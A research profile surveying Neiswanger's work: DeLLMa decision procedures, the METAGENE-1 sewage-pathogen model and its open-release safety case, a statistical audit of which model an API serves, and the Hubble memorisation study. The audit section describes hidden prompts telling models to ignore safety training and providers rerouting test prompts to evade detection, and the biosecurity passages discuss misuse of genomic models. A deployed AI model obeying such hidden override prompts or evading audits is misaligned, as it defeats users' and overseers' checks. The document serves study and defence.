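To check the rankings, Liu and three coauthors, along with five outside volunteers, judged which outcome was better in 412 pairs. GPT-4's rankings matched their choices 68.4% of the time, and the judges agreed with one another 67.0% of the time. The preprint of *DeLLMa* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) used only the authors as judges. They agreed with one another 77.5% of the time and with GPT-4's rankings 70.4% of the time. Both of GPT-4's results were better than chance, which would produce a match at most half the time. But the judges had no better information about next year's fruit market than GPT-4 had, and none of them was a farmer stating their own preferences.

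### Later tests and newer models

Chen and colleagues reran DeLLMa on the same problems with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and got very different results. DeLLMa-Pairs scored 27.5% on fruit, compared with 50.8% for a plain prompt, and 34.2% on stocks, compared with 26.7%. Their own method, DecisionFlow, has the model score the attributes of each option, drop the less relevant ones and combine the rest into a formula. It scored 76.7% on fruit and 64.7% on stocks.

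This is limited evidence, because the DecisionFlow team had a competing method to promote and its tables contain errors. The detailed results for GPT-4o with chain of thought are identical for fruit and stocks, and the fruit results contradict the main table. DecisionFlow's own fruit score ranged from 46% to 77% depending on how many attributes it kept. Still, a drop from 70.0% to 27.5% after a change of model is what one might expect if each test amounts to little more than one observation.

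*PlanU* (2025) tested DeLLMa on a harder problem, stacking blocks when moves can fail. With Mistral-7B, a small model, DeLLMa beat two other prompting methods on two-step tasks but did much worse as the number of steps grew. DeLLMa chooses once and doesn't revise its plan as results come in. The DeLLMa paper lists sequential decisions as a limitation.

Other researchers have studied the underlying problem of whether a model's choices follow from its own probabilities. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that as the penalty for a wrong answer rises, models fall further short of the score they could have achieved by acting on their stated confidence.

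In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026), Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues tested six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families. Each problem offered two actions and gave the cost of both kinds of mistake, so the right choice depended only on whether the model's probability was above a threshold, like the engineer's 20%. When asked for a direct answer, the models contradicted the probability they had just stated in a quarter to a half of their decisions. They also changed their probabilities when shown the costs, although the evidence was the same. Asking for step-by-step reasoning cut the contradictions to between 5% and 8% for the three best models. Fine-tuning reduced them further in most cases, though it worked less well when the costs were described in unfamiliar ways.

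Larger models seem to need less help. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 different questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: kidney-disease screening, the party game Werewolf and social science experiments. They tried to predict a model's decisions in each case from a single number, which they inferred from its answers to the other questions and interpreted as its degree of belief. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Weaker models were much less predictable.

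None of these studies tests the full DeLLMa procedure on a leading 2026 model. If such models already act consistently on their own probabilities, doing the final calculation in code should help less than it did with GPT-4. But a consistent model can still be wrong about next year's harvest, and better forecasts would make DeLLMa's second step more useful than it was in the original tests.

### Neiswanger on delegating decisions

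Neiswanger discussed this work in a July 2025 interview with Kwong for USC's news site. He said human experts can express degrees of confidence and admit the limits of their knowledge, while language models struggle to balance evidence, the likelihood of different outcomes and what the user wants. He was describing the problem more than explaining it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense discuss a more specific cause, the effect of training on calibration.

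Neiswanger wants to combine human judgement with the complementary strengths of language models, which can read long reports quickly and generate many possible futures. He expects the models to be used mostly as advisers, giving business planners more realistic market assessments, helping physicians weigh uncertain symptoms and test results, and offering people better advice on everyday choices. He also named logistics and operations research (the mathematics of running complex organisations) as areas to explore next.

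The DeLLMa paper warns that existing language models can't act optimally under uncertainty and that harm may follow if the public delegates decisions to them. For real use, it recommends extensive field tests or a combination with analysts' judgement.

Some of what he said in the interview goes beyond the published evidence. He described forecasts with "measurable confidence levels that can be verified", but the one check on their calibration was inconclusive. He also said that the system models stakeholders' preferences explicitly and gives recommendations that are acceptable to the people who carry them out. But in both tests, the only stated preference was to make as much money as possible, and the language model did the ranking. DeLLMa could use comparisons made by real stakeholders instead, but the experiments didn't try this.

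### Inspecting a decision

Neiswanger named human auditability as one focus of his future work. He wants interfaces that show users more clearly why a model made a decision and why that decision is the best one. According to the DeLLMa paper, people need to be able to audit a decision to know when to trust it, judge its quality and find the step that went wrong. DeLLMa already produces a decision tree with the possible actions, sampled states, probabilities and utilities.

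In one sense, the tree shows the real reasons for the choice, because code computes the choice from the sampled states and the fitted utilities. Anyone can repeat the calculation, or change a number and see whether the answer changes. An explanation that a chatbot writes after answering directly may not give the real reasons, since the model may have reached the answer in some other way.

But the tree doesn't show why the model called a drought "very likely" or ranked one outcome above another. The model's written explanation is the only account of the rankings, and the examples in the preprint give reason to doubt it. In the problem with apples and grapefruit, DeLLMa correctly chose apples. GPT-4's top-ranked outcome was planting apples in a year when apple prices rise, apple yields stay the same, and grapefruit prices and yields both rise. Grapefruit had been earning more than twice as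 much per acre, so apple prices would have had to rise by more than 140% for apples to be the better crop that year. GPT-4's explanation described apples as "a more reliable choice" and didn't mention this. In another example, the explanation listed the avocado yield first as increased and then, correctly, as decreased.

The explanation for apples also cited the likelihood of the conditions as a reason for the high rank. In an expected-utility calculation, this counts likelihood twice, because the sampling has already made likely states more common. A utility should only measure how good an outcome would be if it happened. The ranking prompt makes this mistake more likely by showing the model its own forecasts. The effect cancels out if the model favours likely states equally for all crops, since every crop is paired with the same states, but not if the model ranks apples higher because a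 good apple price is likely.

People could catch mistakes like these by reading the tree, which is an advantage over a bare recommendation. That would take time, though, because there are 448 outcomes to check (64 sampled states for each of seven fruits), and each one lists 16 factors.

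## Pathogen detection, open release and checks on models, 2025 to 2026

DeLLMa builds a procedure around an already trained language model. In 2025 Neiswanger also worked on two projects that trained models from scratch, one to detect pathogens in sewage and the other to measure what language models memorise. A third project developed a way to check whether a company serves the model it advertises.

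### METAGENE-1

Sewage carries genetic traces of the pathogens infecting a city's residents, so monitoring it could give early warning of an epidemic. Sequencing machines read the DNA and RNA in a sample as millions of short fragments, called reads. These reads are metagenomic data, meaning they come from a mixture of many organisms. In *METAGENE-1*, Liu, Jaghouar and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on more than 1.5 trillion base pairs (letters of genetic code) of this data. Neiswanger is the last of the seven authors, who come from USC, the AI company Prime Intellect and the Nucleic Acid Observatory, a project that monitors wastewater for pathogens.

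The observatory and its partners collected the samples over six months from places including cities in California and Missouri. Most reads are 100 to 300 base pairs long. Kraken 2, a standard classification program, assigned 55% of them to bacteria, 2% to viruses and 2% to eukaryotes, mostly humans. It could not classify the other 41%, so a model trained only on catalogued species would miss much of what is in sewage.

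The team trained METAGENE-1 like a language model. They split the sequences into tokens, using a vocabulary of 1,024 common letter combinations that average about 4.6 base pairs each, and trained the model to predict each token from the ones before it, which requires no labels. For the last 9% of training, they mixed in genomes from known species. Users then fine-tune the model on labelled examples for particular jobs, such as sorting pathogens from harmless reads.

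### Detecting pathogens

The main test used four sets of reads from sequencing runs the team had kept out of training. For each set, they fine-tuned METAGENE-1 and four other genomic models on 1,600 labelled reads and tested them on 2,000 more. They kept the training sets small because real examples of rare pathogens are expensive to identify.

They scored the models with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is calculated from the numbers of true and false positives ($TP$, $FP$) and true and false negatives ($TN$, $FN$).

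$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

On the paper's scale, perfect classification scores 100 and guessing scores about 0. METAGENE-1 averaged 92.96, and the next best model, DNABERT-2, averaged 87.92. If half the reads came from pathogens and the errors were split equally between the two halves, METAGENE-1 would misclassify about 3.5% of reads and DNABERT-2 about 6%.

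METAGENE-1 is by far the largest of the five models, but size alone doesn't explain its lead, since the two Nucleotide Transformer models, with 2.5 billion parameters each, did worse than the much smaller DNABERT-2. Training on wastewater probably helped, because the test reads also came from wastewater. METAGENE-1 also did well on data less like its training data, with the top score on 13 of 28 standard tasks that mostly involve human and animal genomes.

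An error rate of 3.5% would still be far too high for screening raw sewage. Suppose one read in 100,000 comes from a virus that infects humans. Out of 100 million reads, the model would correctly flag about 965 of the 1,000 real ones and wrongly flag about 3.5 million others, so under 0.03% of flagged reads would be real. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more of the real reads, and the benchmark doesn't show how the model would perform at that setting.

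The labels are a more basic limitation. A read counted as a pathogen only if Kraken 2 linked part of it to a human-infecting virus and the read also matched the genome of such a virus in GenBank, a public database. The test therefore measures how well a model reproduces existing tools' classifications of known viruses. If the samples had contained a new virus unlike anything in the databases, its reads would have counted as harmless, and a model that flagged them would have scored lower.

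### Detecting anomalies

Detecting a new pathogen requires a method that doesn't depend on a list of known ones, and the team made a first attempt at such a method. They measured how badly METAGENE-1 predicted each sequence, using the average cross-entropy loss per token, and flagged any sequence with a loss above 3. They tested this on 5,000 wastewater reads and 5,000 sequences each from the human genome, the mouse genome and a random generator.

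| Source | Average loss | F1 score against wastewater |
|---|---|---|
| Wastewater | 1.24 | |
| Human | 5.22 | 0.94 |
| Mouse | 5.38 | 0.91 |
| Random | 5.83 | 0.91 |

A loss of 1.24 corresponds to giving the correct next token a probability of about 29%, and a loss of 5.22 to about 0.5%. The F1 score combines the share of anomalies the method catches with the share of its alarms that are right, and its maximum is 1.

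The separation is clear, but mouse DNA and random letters are easy to distinguish from wastewater reads. A new pathogen would probably be related to viruses already in the sewage, so its reads might look ordinary. The losses of the three unusual groups all lay well above the threshold, so most of the errors must have been false alarms. The F1 scores imply that roughly 10% to 20% of ordinary wastewater reads exceeded the threshold. The ordinary reads also came from the model's training data, which may have made them slightly easier to predict than new ones.

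The model predicted human sequences almost as badly as random ones, even though its training data contained some human DNA. So a high loss may only mean that a sequence is rare in sewage. Liu and colleagues call this an early study and don't claim to have detected a new pathogen.

Anomaly detection is also hard for other systems. *BioSecBench-Surveillance* (2026) tested AI agents, though not METAGENE-1, on seven kinds of pathogen-surveillance task. The agents passed 20% of the anomaly-detection tasks and between 35% and 50% of each of the other six kinds.

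### The case for open release

The team openly released METAGENE-1's weights and training code in January 2025, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. The main danger they considered was that someone might use a genomic model to help design harmful sequences. They concluded that this version "poses minimal risk" and that the benefits justified releasing it.

They argued that METAGENE-1 added little to what was already public, because open genomic models of the same size existed. They noted that it accepts only genetic sequences as input, so users can't give it complicated instructions, and that it has no significant ability to reason. It learned from short fragments and can process only 512 tokens at a time, which makes it poorly suited to designing long sequences. They also expected an open model to help other researchers work on pathogen monitoring.

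These are sensible reasons to expect a low risk, but they all concern how and why the team built the model. The safety section reports no experiment that measured whether METAGENE-1 could contribute to misuse. The paper describes the model as "tailored for detection, not design", but a model that predicts the next token can also generate sequences. Specialists would need to test, under controlled conditions, how useful those sequences would be.

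Later work on other biological models strengthens the case for testing. Wei, Siegel and Henderson summarize their October 2025 paper on biorisk evaluation, which Neiswanger did not co-write, in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*. They report that leaving dangerous data out of training did not reliably keep the related capabilities out of an open model, but that those capabilities are still too modest and unreliable for easy misuse. The finding doesn't refute METAGENE-1's safety case, which rests on short sequences rather than filtering, but it does show that a limit built into a model may be weaker than its developers expect.

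The argument about reasoning may also weaken with time. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that language-model agents give biological models more ways to add to risk, partly by making safeguards easier to remove. A safety assessment of a biological model alone could therefore become outdated even if the model never changes.

Liu and colleagues say that larger models bring additional risks. They call for rigorous safety assessments before anyone releases such models, and commit to doing this for more capable versions of their own model. They don't say how large or capable a model must be to need an assessment, or what result would stop a release. Prime Intellect wrote in its announcement, *METAGENE-1* (2025), that the partners were developing a suite of safety benchmarks for these assessments, but the suite does not appear to have come out.

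The release has at least made outside research possible. In *Sparse Autoencoder Interpretability of the METAGENE-1 Genomic Foundation Model*, Jain, Jackson and colleagues, a student team at Columbia University, searched the model's internal activity for features associated with pathogens. The METAGENE-1 paper had described this kind of work as a way to make genomic models more reliable and reduce their risks. Neiswanger also co-wrote *OpenMETAGENE*, Wang, Liu and colleagues' proposal for an open dataset that would pair short reads with annotations people can interpret. The larger benefit, earlier warning of epidemics, would require much better detection than the published tests have shown.

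### Checking which model a provider serves

Open release also gives people an authentic copy of a model to compare against. Many users reach open models through companies that run them on their own servers and charge for each request. A provider could save money by quantizing the model, or storing its numbers less precisely. It could also fine-tune the model, add hidden instructions or substitute a different model, and the customer would see only the answers.

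In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) developed a statistical test for checking language models that users can access only through an API. Neiswanger is the last of the nine authors.

1. Send the provider 100 ordinary prompts and collect one answer to each.
2. Run an authentic copy of the model, the reference, and collect 100 answers to each prompt.
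3. Score every answer by how surprising its words are to the reference model. At each token, the reference model ranks all possible next tokens from most to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the answer, so an answer with ranks 1, 1 and 4 scores $(0 + 0 + \ln 4)/3$, or about 0.46.
4. Find where the provider's answer falls among the 100 reference answers to the same prompt. If 30 of them have lower scores and 10 tie with it, its position $r$ is a random number between 0.30 and 0.40.
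5. Check whether the 100 positions are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the provider runs the reference model with the same settings, its answer is another draw from the same distribution, so it is equally likely to fall anywhere in a ranking with the reference model's answers. This is the definition of calibration for quantile forecasts, where the reference model makes the forecasts and the provider's answers are the outcomes. An altered model will usually produce too many answers near one end of the ranking or in the middle.

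To measure unevenness, Zhu and colleagues used the Cramér–von Mises statistic. With the $n$ positions sorted from lowest to highest, it is

$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(r_{(k)} - \frac{k-0.5}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}.$$

For four prompts, perfectly even positions are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, which give the minimum value of 0.02. Positions of 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 give 0.61. An unaltered model would produce a value that high less than 5% of the time, so the test would report a difference.

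Ordinary prompts make the audit harder to evade, because a provider that could recognise test questions could send those to the genuine model and everything else to a cheap substitute. A provider might also mix the two at random, so the team varied the substitute's share of answers from 0% to 100% and averaged the probability of detection over that range. A test that never did better than its 5% false-alarm rate would score 0.05.

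The main competing method, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares the two sets of answers character by character. The ranges in the table cover three hidden prompts that tell the model to ignore its safety training.

| What the provider serves | Rank test | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
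| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Mistral-7B, hidden prompt | 0.892–0.895 | 0.766–0.802 |
| Gemma-2-9B, hidden prompt | 0.858–0.893 | 0.753–0.816 |

The rank test was very good at finding hidden prompts and fairly good at finding 4-bit versions, but it mostly missed 8-bit versions. Those misses may matter less to users, because an 8-bit model's answers are very similar to the original's. The test also detected fine-tuning on 500 examples within the first pass through the data. It was less sensitive on some kinds of prompt. For example, its score for 4-bit Gemma fell to 0.136 on coding questions.

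Zhu and colleagues also audited live services. In repeated trials, the rank test flagged Llama-3.2-3B 96% of the time at the provider Nebius and 99% of the time at Novita. When the team ran the same model on a different type of chip, the rate was 9%. The two services therefore behaved differently from the reference, but this does not prove that either company secretly swapped the model, because different software or settings can also change the answers. MMD flagged Mistral at another provider every time, mostly because the service left out a space at the start of each answer. The missing space did not affect the rank test, which flagged Mistral 19% of the time.

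The method needs a reference copy of the model, so it works only on models with public weights, and outsiders cannot use it to check OpenAI's or Anthropic's closed models. It also requires 10,000 answers from the reference copy, which takes little hardware for the small models in the study but would take far more for the largest open ones. The team did not test the method against a provider that knew how the audit worked and used that knowledge to choose which prompts to reroute.

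### Measuring memorisation with Hubble

Comparing answers can show that a model has changed, but not what it learned in training. Language models sometimes memorise passages from copyrighted books, personal details or the answers to test questions. With an ordinary model, it is hard to tell whether a sentence is easy to reproduce because it appeared often in the training data or because it is predictable anyway.

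*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025), on which Neiswanger is the ninth of ten authors, addressed this with a controlled experiment. The team trained eight main models, one for each combination of two sizes (1 or 8 billion parameters), two amounts of training text (100 or 500 billion tokens) and two versions of the text. The standard version was a filtered collection of web pages, and the other had extra texts planted in it, including book passages, invented biographies, chat logs and test questions.

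The team randomly assigned each planted text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They also removed web pages that already contained the planted texts. Because the assignment was random, differences between the groups show the effect of repetition itself. The planted texts made up only 0.08% of the smaller collection, and the models' general abilities did not decline.

The main finding is that memorisation depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the training data, as well as on the number of copies. The 8-billion-parameter model memorised less when the same number of copies was spread across 500 billion training tokens than across 100 billion. Larger models memorised more than smaller ones from the same data.

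In six further runs with the small model, the team tested the effect of timing by planting the texts during only part of training. Texts that appeared only in the first quarter had left no measurable trace by the end, while those that appeared only in the last quarter were easier to extract than texts spread over the whole run.

Wei and colleagues therefore recommend diluting sensitive data in a larger collection and placing it early in training. Early placement only works if developers know which data are sensitive, and then they could often just remove the data. Dilution may also work less well in practice, because the experiment held the number of copies fixed, while a developer who collects more of the web will usually pick up more copies of the same text. It is also uncertain how far the results apply to commercial models, since Llama 3, for example, trained on about 15 trillion tokens,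 30 times as many as the largest Hubble runs.

Someone who already knew a lot about a person could extract that person's private details more easily. When a biography had appeared 16 times, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller collection could pick out a missing detail with nearly 100% accuracy if the prompt contained the rest of the biography. Accuracy was much lower when the prompt contained only the name. The authors treat all such results as lower bounds, since a better prompt might extract more.

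Hubble also shows that leaked test questions can distort comparisons between models by raising a model's score without making it better at the task. On three of the benchmarks, a single copy of a question in the smaller collection raised accuracy on that question. Accuracy on unseen questions from the same benchmarks barely improved, and on one, WinoGrande, it fell.

### Statements on AI risk and governance

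The safety section of the METAGENE-1 paper, which Neiswanger wrote with six others, contains the clearest position on AI governance published under his name. He does not appear to have published a paper on AI safety in 2026, or to have spoken publicly about catastrophic risk from AI, regulation or how fast AI should advance. The July 2025 interview with Kwong covers none of these last three subjects. His technical work is weak evidence of his views on them, since a researcher could want better audits of AI providers and either support or oppose new laws.

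The METAGENE-1 tests measure pathogen detection in genetic sequences, not what chatbots know about weapons. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced the best-known benchmark of hazardous knowledge in language models in *The WMDP Benchmark*, which Neiswanger did not co-author.
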